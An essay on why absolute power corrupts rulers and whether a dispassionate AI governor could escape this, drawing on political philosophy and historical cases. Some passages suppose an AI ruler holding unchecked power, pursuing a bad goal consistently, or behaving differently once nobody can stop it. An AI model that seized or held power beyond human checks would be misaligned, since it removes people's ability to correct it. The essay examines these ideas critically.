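# The incorruptible artificial ruler: why absolute power corrupts, and whether a perfectly rational governor could escape it

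## What it means for power to corrupt, and for a ruler to be perfectly rational

The incorruptible artificial ruler is an imagined machine that holds final political power and never turns it to bad ends, because it lacks human appetites and loyalties. The idea grew out of two older ones. Historians and philosophers have long thought that unchecked power makes its holders worse. Most people know this thought from Lord Acton's line that absolute power "corrupts absolutely" (letter reprinted in Econlib, 2013). Reformers have long answered that power should go to something that reasons without passion. They first proposed law, later an impersonal civil service, and now artificial intelligence (AI).

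In steps, the argument for the machine runs like this:

1. Absolute power corrupts the people who hold it.
2. It corrupts them through their passions and their private interests.
3. Engineers could build a machine that has no passions and no private interests.
4. So such a machine could hold absolute power and stay uncorrupted.

Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, seriously defends something close to this. He compares government by AI to a road full of self-driving cars, where there is no road rage because there are no hormone-driven drivers. He lists both cognitive failings in humans (small memories, slow reasoning, error) and psychological ones (vested interests, emotion under weak rational control, a love of political combat). Only the psychological failings bear on corruption, since a king with a poor memory may govern badly without having been corrupted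 by power.

To conclude from step 4 that such a machine should rule, we need a further premise about legitimacy, the right to rule, because a ruler could rule well without having that right. Bartlett comes close to this conclusion when he suggests that people may be able to control themselves only by ceding control to their technology.

### Absolute power, and a kind of corruption wider than bribery

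Absolute power is power over others that no person or institution can check, contest or remove. By that definition, hardly any rulers in history have had it. Roman emperors had guards who could kill them, and modern dictators have had generals who could overthrow them. Past rulers only approximated absolute power, so their conduct is weaker evidence about its effects than it seems.

The philosopher Mark Philp notes in *Corruption* (1998) that modern theories concentrate on the misuse of public office for private gain, while classical accounts focused on a collapse of civic virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* entry, Plato, Aristotle and Machiavelli saw corruption largely as rulers governing for themselves or their faction instead of for the common good. The same entry gives an example of corruption without private gain, in which police officers fabricate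 evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice.

In this argument, power corrupts a ruler when holding it leads the ruler to turn from the good of the ruled to other ends, such as money, glory, survival in office or a doctrine.

Maximilien Robespierre, the French revolutionary, is a good test of the difference between being corrupted by money and being corrupted by power. Journalists in the Jacobin Club, his political base, began calling him "the Incorruptible" in 1790, and enemies who later searched his private life for scandal found very little. In May 1791 he tried to abolish the death penalty, but in June 1794 he took a leading part in the Law of Prairial, which sped up trials of the Revolution's enemies. The historian Marisa Linton, in *The Choices of Maximilien Robespierre* (2015), warns against blaming him for the whole Terror, since the deputies of the National Convention chose it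 together and he never controlled the Revolution. Money did not corrupt him, but whether power did, or war and fear, is open to argument.

Defining corruption as a change in the ruler's ends, without regard to blame, leaves open whether a machine can be corrupted. The causal theory of institutional corruption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, would settle that question too quickly. It counts an act as corrupt if the act tends to undermine an institution's processes or purposes, or to spoil the character of someone who holds a role in it. It also assumes that only human beings have minds and moral agency, so only they can be culpably corrupt. A machine would then be beyond blame whatever it did, but that would not make its subjects any better off.

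### Six routes from power to bad rule

Power can lead to bad rule by changing a ruler's motives, attracting power-hungry candidates, making the ruler depend on supporters, isolating him from criticism, encouraging him to justify himself, and revealing faults he already had.

When most people say that power corrupts, they mean that it changes a ruler's motives. In *Life of Sulla, 30*, Plutarch describes the Roman general Sulla as a merry youth who was easily moved to tears. After winning the civil war, Sulla calmly addressed the senate while his men slaughtered six thousand captives within earshot. Plutarch thought conduct like this gave high office a reputation for making people capricious, vain and cruel.

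But Plutarch declined to say whether power had changed Sulla or only revealed a baseness that was there from the start. Revealing a ruler's existing character is a separate way for power to lead to cruelty, and the emperor Tiberius is the standard example. Near the end of the sixth book of Tacitus's *Annals*, available in translation at the Internet Classics Archive, the senator Arruntius says that absolute power had perverted and changed Tiberius, but Tacitus's own closing verdict is that the emperor simply followed his inclinations once fear and shame had fallen away. The two processes look alike from outside because in both, decent conduct is followed by cruelty. To tell them apart, one would need to know what the ruler would have done earlier if nobody could have punished him, and neither Plutarch nor Tacitus could know that. A ruler whose aims stay fixed would solve the problem of changed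 motives, but if power reveals existing motives, one needs to know the ruler's aims before handing over power, and fixing bad aims would only make matters worse.

Dependence on supporters constrains good rulers as well as bad ones. The emperor Pertinax set out to reverse the extravagance of his predecessor Commodus and paid the Praetorian Guard only half the bonus it expected. Its soldiers killed him in March AD 193, less than three months into his reign. History Skills' *The chaos of AD 193* gives the unpaid money as the main grievance. Leveritt (2016), following the ancient historian Cassius Dio, adds that a man named Laetus had been murdering guardsmen and claiming that Pertinax had ordered it. On either account, an emperor who wanted to live had to satisfy the guard before he satisfied the public. This pressure exists only where power falls short of absolute, since a ruler whom nobody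 could remove would not need to satisfy his supporters.

The auction that followed is an example of selection. According to Livius' *Didius Julianus (2)*, the city prefect offered each guardsman 20,000 sesterces for the throne, and the senator Didius Julianus, shouting from the foot of the camp rampart, won it with 25,000. Such auctions are rare, but the political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Corruptible* that power generally attracts corruptible people. The University of Oxford says his book draws on more than 500 interviews with a wide range of leaders. Interviews with people who already hold power are a weak way to separate selection from change, because both may have happened before the interview. Strictly, selection is not corruption, because the ruler already had the same character before gaining power.

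Even a ruler with good aims can become isolated from criticism. Subordinates who fear him, or hope for something from him, stop bringing bad news, and his policies gradually stop serving the people while he believes all is well. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. To reach that figure, he slaughtered so much of the herd that output collapsed.

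Through self-justification, a ruler argues himself into corruption. Robespierre, in *Justification of the Use of Terror*, a speech of February 1794, told the Convention that terror was "an emanation of virtue". He reasoned that virtue means preferring the public interest to every private one, that the republic's enemies were conspiring against that interest, that justice against them must be prompt and severe, and that terror is nothing other than prompt and severe justice. In Linton's reading, he cared far more about being in the right than about power, which is perhaps why he found this reasoning so compelling.

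Step 2 requires these routes to work through passion, but not all of them do. Changed motives clearly do, at least as Plutarch describes them. Selection does only partly. Hunger for office is a passion, but the sorting happens outside the ruler, and a contest that rewards clinging to power will favour candidates that cling to it whether or not they feel anything. Dependence and isolation require no passion in the ruler. A perfectly calm emperor in Pertinax's place would have had every reason to pay the guard in full, and a leader without vanity would still have received false promises from frightened officials. Pride usually contributes to self-justification, but a goal held with complete certainty and a plausible chain of inference would be enough. Whether disclosure involves passion depends on what power reveals. In Tiberius's case it revealed appetites, but it could also reveal an aim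 held without passion, which good behaviour had served while others could punish bad behaviour.

Step 2 is therefore too strong. Removing a ruler's passions would close one route to corruption and narrow some of the others.

### Three senses of "perfectly rational"

A perfectly rational governor is an imagined ruler whose decisions follow from reasons alone. The phrase has at least three meanings, and most of the appeal of the artificial ruler comes from treating them as the same.

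In one sense, an agent is rational when it chooses consistent and effective means to whatever ends it has. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing towards quitting. Consistency applies to beliefs as well. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, imagine a cook who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. To be consistent, she must give up at least one of these beliefs. But being rational in this sense puts very little limit on what an agent's ends may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry therefore distinguishes whether an attitude fits with the agent's other attitudes from whether the agent has reason to hold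 it.

People also call someone rational who is free of passion and bias, as they hope a judge will be. This differs from choosing means well, which a man driven by passion can do if he plans his revenge for ten years without a mistake. Claims for AI rule rely heavily on the dispassionate kind of rationality. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) lists the usual grounds: AI detects more than people do, human biases and moods do not disturb it, and it has no stake in the outcome. The paper disputes these grounds, arguing that training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) affect what a system detects, so it detects more mainly where its designers prepared it to. The paper also argues that detecting more does not amount to judging better.

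The third meaning is responding correctly to moral reasons. This involves recognising, for instance, that a policy's cruelty counts against it, giving that fact its proper weight, and acting accordingly. Philosophers disagree about whether this is part of rationality at all. Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental* that if practical rationality were only a matter of choosing suitable means to one's ends, it would not always be rational to be moral. On that view, a governor's perfect rationality would not guarantee that it acts morally.

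A ruler can satisfy some of these meanings and badly fail others. For example, a ruler has 1,000 doses of a medicine and 2,000 patients. Half of the patients are old and will die without a dose. The other half are workers who will recover anyway, but a dose would get them back to work a week sooner. The ruler's goal is to keep national output as high as possible, so it gives every dose to the workers, gaining 1,000 weeks of work and losing 1,000 lives. Its choice is consistent, and no other allocation would have served the goal better. It took no bribe, favoured no cousin, felt no contempt for the old and applied one rule to everybody. But it missed the most obvious moral fact in the case, that a life matters more than a week's work.

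The obvious fix is to give the ruler a better goal, such as saving as many lives as possible, and in this case that works. But the improvement comes from whoever chose the new goal, and the ruler is as consistent and calm as it was before. The new goal also doesn't settle every case. If one dose could save either a 20-year-old patient or an 80-year-old, both choices save one life, and someone still has to decide whether age should matter.

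*What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020) describes a system that governs by algorithm as working from a set of preferences, which come from a dictator, an elite or the people. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bartlett sets aside the debate over what "good" means in "good government" and asks for government that is intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. Apart from "reasonable", which could mean several things, these qualities concern how well a government pursues its goals rather than which goals it has.

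This leaves a gap in step 4 even if every earlier step is true. A machine that pursues a bad end from its first day in office is uncorrupted by definition, because it has not turned away from anything, but the old people in the example still die.

### Ruling and advising

An artificial ruler, in the strict sense, makes the final political decisions, while a machine that only advises leaves them to people. Much of what governments do with AI could fall into either category. The word "algocracy", which *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* traces to a 2006 work by Aneesh, blurs this distinction because it covers both rule in which algorithms make public decisions and rule in which they only tightly constrain them. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) draws the line where algorithms stop aiding human government and begin to substitute for human judgement.

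Thomas Hobbes gives a sharper test in *Leviathan*. A command gives no reason beyond the will of the person who issues it, while counsel argues from the benefit to the person who receives it. People can be obliged to obey a command but not to follow counsel, and someone who promises to follow counsel turns it into a command. By this test, an AI adviser becomes a ruler when officials bind themselves to adopt its recommendations, whatever its title. Habit could presumably have the same effect as a promise. If a minister signs every recommendation because she has neither the time nor the knowledge to refuse one, she makes the decision only formally. Writers on AI call the transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems a handoff, or handover, and it need not happen on any particular date.

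Hobbes's account of counsel also implies that a machine's lack of passion is at least as strong a reason to make it an adviser as to make it a ruler. His first condition for a good counsellor is that the counsellor's interests should not conflict with those of the person counselled, and he complained that human advisers often have ends and passions of their own, which make their advice suspect. A machine with no interests would meet that condition as well as anything could. A human ruler could still refuse its advice, but would also keep final power, and so could still be corrupted by that power or ignore good advice.

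## Philosophers on why no person can be trusted with absolute power

The argument for a machine ruler begins from the claim that absolute power corrupts whoever holds it. Philosophers defended versions of this claim for more than two thousand years before psychologists began to test it. Some thought power changes a ruler, while others thought it lets him do what he already wanted, or leaves nobody able to correct him. Several also made an exception for a ruler better than any ordinary human, and the idea of handing power to something non-human grew out of that exception.

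### Whether power changes people or only frees them

In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, the character Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd goes to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both men would behave the same way. He reasons that people act justly because they fear the consequences of acting otherwise, so anyone the ring freed from those consequences would take whatever he wanted.

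Invisibility gives the shepherd impunity, which is one part of absolute power. In Glaucon's argument, this power reveals desires the shepherd already had before he found the ring. The argument is also only a prediction, which Glaucon makes on behalf of popular opinion, hoping that Socrates will refute it.

Socrates spends most of the dialogue replying. He argues that a just person is one whose reason governs his appetites, and that such a person would not want the things the ring could get him. If that is right, some people could safely hold great power, and Plato proposes that philosophers should be kings. He adds safeguards beyond their good character. His rulers own no land, houses or gold, and have no private families to enrich. They take the highest office at fifty, after decades of training, and do so reluctantly because they would rather be doing philosophy. The ban on property is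 meant to keep their motives from changing, and the preference for reluctant rulers is meant to keep out people who want power. But Plato gives the other citizens no way to remove a philosopher-king who goes wrong.

He was less trusting in a late dialogue, the *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926). Its main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, says that it is hard enough to see that politics should serve the public interest, and that private people also gain when it does. He adds that even a man who fully understood this would be corrupted if he became an autocrat who answered to nobody. His "mortal nature" would drive him to seek pleasure and avoid pain, and he would come to put both aims ahead of justice. On this account, power changes a ruler's motives even when he starts out knowing what is right. A supporter of machine rule could accept all of this, because the corruption comes from pleasure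 and pain, and could argue that a machine feels neither.

It is uncertain why Plato became more pessimistic, if he did. The scholar Gregory Vlastos thought the cause was his disappointment with Dionysius the Younger, the ruler of Syracuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) argues that this is implausible because Plato already thought Dionysius had been badly brought up and was a poor philosopher, so his failure was no evidence about what power would do to a good one. Plato seems to have thought that villainous associates ruined Dion, a Syracusan who came closer to his ideal. If the encyclopedia is right, Plato had no test case for his claim that power would corrupt even a wise ruler.

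Plato did offer some history, though, and it suggests a different route to corruption. He says the Persian king Cyrus let his advisers speak freely and respected anyone who could give good counsel. But Cyrus was away fighting for most of his life, and the people who raised his sons let no one oppose the boys and made everyone praise whatever they said or did. One son, Cambyses, killed his brother and then lost the throne through drink and debauchery. Darius, who had not grown up in a palace, restored the kingdom, but he raised his own son Xerxes in the same luxury, and Xerxes repeated most of Cambyses' misfortunes.

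This is an argument about isolation from criticism. The comparison is fairly good in form, because it sets fathers beside sons who held the same throne. But it is weak as history, and the Athenian himself calls his account of Cyrus "a kind of divination". It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no human could bear unchecked power, because Cyrus and Darius had roughly the same power as their sons, and Plato thinks they governed well. In this part of the dialogue, the Athenian limits his general lesson to souls that are "young and irresponsible", where "irresponsible" means answerable to nobody.

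### Putting law in the ruler's place

If no human can be trusted to rule, one response is to look for a ruler who isn't human, as the god Kronos does in a myth Plato tells. Kronos knew that no human being could control all human affairs without becoming proud and unjust, so he put cities under daemons, beings nobler than humans, just as people put herdsmen rather than oxen in charge of cattle. The daemons gave people peace, order and justice. That age is over, but Plato says people can imitate it by obeying the immortal part of themselves, reason, and "giving to reason's ordering the name of law". Bury notes that this is a pun, since the Greek *nomos* (law) sounds like *nous* (reason).

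Like the modern argument for a machine ruler, this one starts from the claim that power corrupts every human being and concludes that something of a different kind should rule. But a ruler's superiority to its subjects would not by itself make it care about them. Herdsmen keep animals for milk, wool and meat, and in the *Republic* Plato has Thrasymachus, a cynic about politics, say that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own benefit or their master's. In the myth, people are safe only because Kronos loved them and chose daemons who would look after them.

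Plato considered rule by law only second best. The Athenian speaker in his dialogue argues that a man born with a divine gift for ruling would need no laws over him, since no law is mightier than knowledge. But such a nature exists nowhere, he says, "except in small degree", so people must settle for laws, which lay down general principles but can't provide for every case.

In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether it is better to live under the best man or the best laws. The case for law is that it has no passions, while passion sways every human being. On this view, the rule of law is the rule of God and reason alone, and a human ruler adds a beast. In the translation in *Politics (Excerpts)*, spirit, the part of the soul that feels anger and pride, "corrupts rulers, even the best among them". Everyone already has these passions, but a ruler's affect far more people, so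 Aristotle's argument is closer to the view that power discloses a ruler's motives than to the view that it changes them.

Aristotle considers the objection that law is too general to fit every case. He mentions that doctors in Egypt could depart from the written treatment after the fourth day, because a doctor who always follows the book will sometimes harm his patient. Defenders of law reply that a doctor earns his fee by curing people and seldom has a reason to favour one patient over another, whereas officials do many things out of spite or partiality. They add that a patient who suspected his enemies of bribing his doctor would rather be treated by the book.

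That reply makes the choice between rules and judgement depend on how much people distrust whoever would do the judging. A rule that is wrong in one case out of ten is better than a ruler who is biased in two out of ten, but worse than one who is biased in one out of fifty. Where the law gives no answer, Aristotle's advocates of law would leave the decision to officials trained by it, preferably many of them. Aristotle says a large group is harder to corrupt than one man, just as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one.

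Aristotle presents much of this material as what people on one side of a dispute say, although readers often take the line about law being reason without desire as his settled view. He then suggests that what these people say may be true for some communities and not for others. In his view, if one person's virtue exceeded everyone else's combined, it would be wrong to exile him or make him take turns at being ruled, and the others should obey him. So Aristotle, like Plato, did not think that unchecked rule was wrong in every conceivable case.

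Sadler (2012), in *Aneu Orexeōs Nous*, argues that law is not free of passion even on Aristotle's own account. People's desires still affect it at every stage, because people debate and draft the laws, interpret them and apply them to particular cases. Law also works well only if at least some of these people are virtuous. A judge who dislikes a defendant, for example, can read a statute harshly.

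Plato had raised a more basic worry about who writes the laws. In his *Laws*, the Athenian reports the view that any government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws mainly to keep itself in power and then calls them justice. He answers that laws made for one faction are not true laws, and that magistrates should be servants of the law. This may be correct as a definition, but it doesn't help people who live under laws made for one faction.

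Law was the first candidate for a passionless ruler, but it handles unusual cases badly and serves whatever ends lawmakers gave it. A machine that could examine every case on its merits might overcome the first weakness, but it would still serve whatever ends its makers gave it.

### Judges in their own cause

John Locke's argument in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) depends much less on what power does to a ruler's character. Locke argued that without government, each person has to judge his own quarrels. Because self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, they need a common judge to whom both sides can appeal. An absolute monarch can settle quarrels between his subjects, but a subject with a complaint against the monarch has nobody to appeal to. The monarch is therefore a judge in his own cause, and unlike an ordinary neighbour he has an army. Locke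 compared accepting this arrangement to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

Locke says that a man who would have been insolent and harmful in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne. In this argument, power need not make the monarch worse, because it discloses the character he already had. Locke adds that learning and religion might be found to justify everything the man does on the throne, while soldiers silence anyone who questions it, so self-justification and isolation contribute too.

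Locke attributes partiality to self-love, but part of his argument would apply even to a ruler who had none. A perfectly calm ruler can still be mistaken about whether he has wronged someone, and if his position leaves nobody able to overrule him, the mistake stands.

Immanuel Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) explains why putting someone above the ruler doesn't solve the problem. Every human being wants a law that limits everyone's freedom but is tempted to exempt himself from it, so humans need a master who can force them to obey. That master must also be human, so he will feel the same temptation and need a master too. Kant thinks electing several rulers doesn't help, because each will abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. He concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since nothing perfectly straight can be made from such "crooked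 wood". This is again an account of disclosure, in which power reveals selfish impulses that everyone has, and the highest master differs from other people only in that nobody restrains him.

Supporters of an artificial ruler reject Kant's premise that the master must come "only from the human race". A master with no impulse to exempt itself from the law would need no master of its own, so the regress would end there. Kant's argument gives no reason to think such a master is impossible, but it doesn't show how anyone could recognise one.

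Another way out is to have human rulers check one another. Kant pictures authority as a hierarchy in which the person at the top has nobody above him, but officials can also hold each other to account. Plato designed something like this for the imaginary city of the *Laws*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, auditors examine the officials, but any citizen can accuse an auditor of corruption, and a court that includes the other auditors then judges the case. The dialogue also has a council of highly educated citizens to whom, in one passage, the city "must be handed over". Some scholars think that this brings back the philosopher-kings. According to the encyclopedia, however, giving the council unlimited power would be in serious tension with the rest of the dialogue, where even people with full knowledge are corruptible.

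Montesquieu made mutual checking a general principle in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that experience shows everyone who has power is inclined to abuse it, and goes on until he meets a limit, and that even virtue needs limits. His remedy was to arrange a government so that one power stops another, by separating the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge.

In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States, James Madison argued that ambition would make officials use their powers against each other. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. A senator who wants to be important will resist a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, because losing them would make senators less important. His resistance benefits the public even if he cares only about himself.

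Kant made a similar observation about nature. He wrote that trees in a forest grow straight because they compete with their neighbours for light, whereas a tree standing alone grows stunted and twisted. He used this image just before the one about crooked wood. Together, the two images suggest that competition can straighten people to some extent, and that an absolute ruler, who has no competitors, is least able to benefit from it.

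Mutual checks can fail if officials collude, or if one of them becomes strong enough to ignore the others. Madison therefore treated the government's dependence on voters as the main control and the division of powers as an additional precaution. His system also depends on the passions that the defenders of law wanted to keep out. Officials without ambition or pride might not bother to defend their offices, so replacing Madison's officials with dispassionate ones would not improve the system unless the replacements had some other reason to resist each other.

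In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rejected Plato's idea of philosopher-kings. We should not expect kings to become philosophers or philosophers to become kings, he wrote, and we should not want it either, because possessing power unavoidably corrupts the free judgement of reason. Kant thought rulers should instead let philosophers speak in public and listen to their advice.

Kant's claim that power corrupts reason's own judgement is potentially the most damaging of the philosophers' claims to the idea of a perfectly rational governor. Plato and Aristotle thought that power, or the passions of the powerful, overwhelmed reason from outside. Kant places the corruption in reason's own judgement, although he held elsewhere that reason can move people to act without help from desire. He doesn't say in this passage how power corrupts judgement. If it does so because rulers enjoy flattery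 and hate to admit mistakes, a ruler without vanity would be safe. But if the cause is that nobody contradicts a ruler and he never faces the consequences of his errors, any reasoner could suffer from it, including an artificial one.

### Acton's maxim

The most famous statement about power and corruption comes from an argument about how to write history. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), Acton and Mandell Creighton discussed Acton's critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy. Acton wanted to judge the popes more harshly, which is a little surprising, since he was a Catholic and Creighton was an Anglican clergyman. Acton objected that Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, even though popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws.

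As Acton understood him, Creighton wanted historians to judge popes and kings differently from other men, presuming that they had done no wrong. Acton answered that any presumption should go against the holders of power, and should become stronger as their power increases. He argued that courts usually can't try such people, so the judgement of historians has to make up for it. He then wrote: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

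In context, the maxim supports a rule about the burden of proof. A historian could follow Acton's rule and still acquit a particular king if the evidence was good enough. Acton also worded the maxim more carefully than most people remember, writing only that power "tends to" corrupt. He drops that qualification for absolute power, and in the next sentence he writes of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority". He seems to have regarded corruption as a risk for ordinary officials and as close to inevitable for absolute rulers.

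He gives no mechanism for either claim. His examples include the report that Elizabeth I asked Mary Stuart's gaoler to murder her, and the charge that William III ordered the extirpation of a Scottish clan. These show powerful people doing terrible things, but not whether power changed them, attracted them or merely gave them the opportunity. Acton even says that great men are almost always bad when they have only influence and no authority, which suggests that much of the badness comes before authority. The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib, argues from the passage that an office that excuses its holder will attract people who want to get away with things. This selection effect is a reasonable addition, but it isn't in Acton's letter.

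Acton's way of judging people also makes his conclusion hard to avoid. One of the rules for historians that he attached to the letter reads, "The final judgment depends on the worst action." Someone who commands armies for thirty years has many more chances to do something unforgivable than a village schoolmaster. Historians who judged both by their worst action would usually judge the commander more harshly, even if power had no effect on character. A fair test of the maxim would have to compare how people behave when they have similar opportunities, or how the same person behaves before and after gaining power.

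Creighton took the criticism well. In the reply that Econlib quotes, he admitted that he had been wrong about Pope Sixtus IV, who authorised the Spanish Inquisition, and wrote of him, "I think he knew better." This concession concerned one pope's responsibility and neither strengthened nor weakened the general claim about power.

### Would power corrupt everyone, or can nobody tell whom it would spare?

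The philosophers' arguments could support the strong conclusion that absolute power would corrupt every human being who held it, or the weaker one that some people might resist it but nobody can identify them reliably enough to take the risk.

None of these writers proves that no person can be trusted with absolute power. Plato and Kant assert it as a fact about human nature, and Plato weakens the claim by adding that incorruptible natures exist to a small degree. Aristotle allows for a person of outstanding virtue. Montesquieu appeals to experience, but experience shows only what happened to people who held power, and they were not a random sample of humanity.

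The weaker conclusion has much better support. Most of what we know about a candidate comes from watching him while other people can still punish him, and a clever, ambitious person would behave well under those conditions too. The only conclusive test is to give him Gyges' ring, but nobody can take absolute power back from him if he turns out to be unfit for it.

Even a good test would not help much if incorruptible people were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people in a group of 1,000 could hold absolute power without being corrupted. A test recognises all 50 but also wrongly passes one in ten of the other 950. Of the 145 people who pass, 95 would become corrupt, so a ruler picked at random from them would become corrupt about two times in three. Madison needed only the weaker claim, in *Federalist* No. 10, that enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm, which could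 be true even if there were plenty of them. The argument also applies to any non-human candidate that might behave differently once nobody could stop it.

George Washington is the usual American counterexample, but he never held absolute political power. He resigned his command of the army in 1783, when he might have tried to seize power, and left the presidency after two terms, when he could probably have won a third. This is good evidence that holding great power does not always make people cling to it. But Washington answered to Congress as a general and faced courts, legislators and elections as president, so his example can't show that anyone would be safe with absolute power.

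Washington's power over the people he enslaved was much closer to absolute, and his record there is worse. While he was president in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania law let enslaved people whose owners were not residents claim their freedom after six months in the state. Washington had enslaved members of his household sent out of the state before they reached the limit, and told his secretary to hide the reason from them and from the public. When a young woman named Ona Judge escaped in 1796, he tried to get her back. His will later provided for the people he owned to be freed. This doesn't prove that power corrupted him, since he had grown up with slavery and shared its assumptions, but it shows that a man who is scrupulous when others can check him may be much less so when they can't.

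Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor from 161 to 180, is fairly good evidence against the stronger conclusion that everyone with absolute power turns away from the public good. He came about as close to such power as anyone did, and ancient historians generally admired him. At the start of his reign he insisted on sharing the throne with his adoptive brother, and in the private notebook now called the *Meditations* he warned himself against turning into a Caesar and being stained by the purple. But the historians who praised him came largely from the senatorial class, which liked emperors who treated senators with respect, and Christians suffered persecution during his reign. He also had to worry about the army, and one of his generals proclaimed himself emperor in 175.

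Marcus is no evidence against the weaker claim. He and the three emperors before him had each been adopted by their predecessors, but Marcus had a surviving son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor when the boy was fifteen. Commodus became one of Rome's most notorious rulers. Marcus may have felt he had little choice, because passing over a living son could have started a civil war. Yet few people have been better qualified to judge who could bear that kind of power, or have had longer to observe the candidate. Locke thought the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to a people's liberty, because their subjects let them act without limits, and worse successors then claimed the same freedom as a right.

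## What the record of rulers shows

Plato and Acton argued from a handful of kings and popes. Political scientists have since compiled records of more than a thousand national leaders and compared those who faced strong checks with those who faced weak ones. Hardly any of these leaders held strictly absolute power, so the comparisons are between greater and lesser degrees of power. They are also better evidence of the effects of a ruler's position than of his character.

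### Paying the people who keep a ruler in office

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain good and bad government without assuming that some rulers are better people than others. Its developers, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), define the selectorate as the citizens with a chance of joining the ruler's winning coalition, the group whose support he needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy both groups are large. In an autocracy with rigged elections, the selectorate may include every adult, but the ruler depends on only a few of them, perhaps some generals and party bosses.

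A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, such as cash or government contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone else too. Each extra supporter adds to the cost of private rewards, but a water system costs the same however many of its users are supporters. So a ruler who needs few supporters does best by paying them privately, but public goods become the better choice as the number he needs grows.

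Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million adults, all in the selectorate, and a budget of $100 million a year. If the ruler spent it all on public works, each adult would gain benefits worth $2,000. A ruler who needs only 100 supporters could instead pay each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer. A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters could pay them only $1,000 each, so they would prefer the public works. Supporters do better from private payments only if there are fewer than 50,000 of them. When the ruler with 100 supporters pays them the $100 million, the country loses public works worth $2 billion.

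He doesn't even have to hand out all of it. A rival could promise the 100 supporters the full $1 million each for the first year, but once in power he could pick a new hundred from the million adults. If he picked at random, a supporter who had defected to him would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 10 if the coalition had 100,000 members. The present ruler can therefore offer his 100 supporters a safe $200,000 a year, and anyone who expects the arrangement to last more than five years earns more by staying loyal. The payments cost $20 million a year and leave the ruler $80 million to spend as he likes.

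Even a perfectly benevolent ruler who inherited the coalition of 100 would have to find that $20 million every year before building a single school, just as Pertinax had to pay the Praetorian Guard.

The ruler can choose how to spend the other $80 million. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) assumes that all leaders want to stay in office and then to control as much money as they can, but he accepts that a civic-minded autocrat could spend the surplus on good works. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples, but thinks such people are rare. He also thinks that Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro sincerely wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it. In *Dateline Congo*, a popular version of the argument, he writes that the difference between good and bad rule depends on how many people a leader has to keep happy. That goes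 further than his theory supports, because the size of the coalition determines what the ruler must spend on supporters, while his aims and judgement determine what he does with the rest.

### One king in two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at once under very different constraints.

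In Belgium, Leopold could dismiss ministers and delay bills, but he had to work with a parliament and its voters. Only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote at first, still a fairly broad franchise for the time. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building in 1886 and an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve.

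Leopold never set foot in the Congo, where he depended on little more than the Force Publique, the armed force that collected rubber for him. He paid its men low salaries and large commissions, set rubber quotas, and held them to no law. They beat, maimed and killed people who fell short. They also earned rewards for killing rebels, which they proved with severed hands, so they began mutilating people indiscriminately. Bueno de Mesquita repeats an estimate that as many as ten million people may have died, though nobody had taken a census and the true number is very uncertain.

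The comparison has two weaknesses. Belgian ministers and legislators deserve some of the credit for Belgium's reforms. Leopold may also have cared about Belgians but not Africans, in which case racism could explain the difference as well as institutions do. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997, was the same race as his subjects, and also looted the country and murdered on a large scale. Mobutu's rule is good evidence that the Congo could be governed terribly without a racist ruler, but it can't show that racism made no difference to what Leopold did.

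Bueno de Mesquita argues that the real Leopold was the owner of the Congo rather than the king of Belgium, because in the Congo he could design whatever government he wanted. On this reading, power revealed a character that Belgian institutions had kept in check. The dates fit this reading better than a general change of character, since Leopold was promoting public works in Belgium while his agents were terrorising the Congo. But owning the Congo may have changed how he thought about the people who lived there, and his conduct in Belgium could not show that.

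### The dictator's information problem

A ruler whom everyone fears has trouble finding out what people think of him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe uses the emperor Nero as an example in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a 1998 book chapter. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else, and he entered musical contests as emperor. He could not tell from winning whether he played well. Wintrobe argues that the more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less he knows about their real opinions, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

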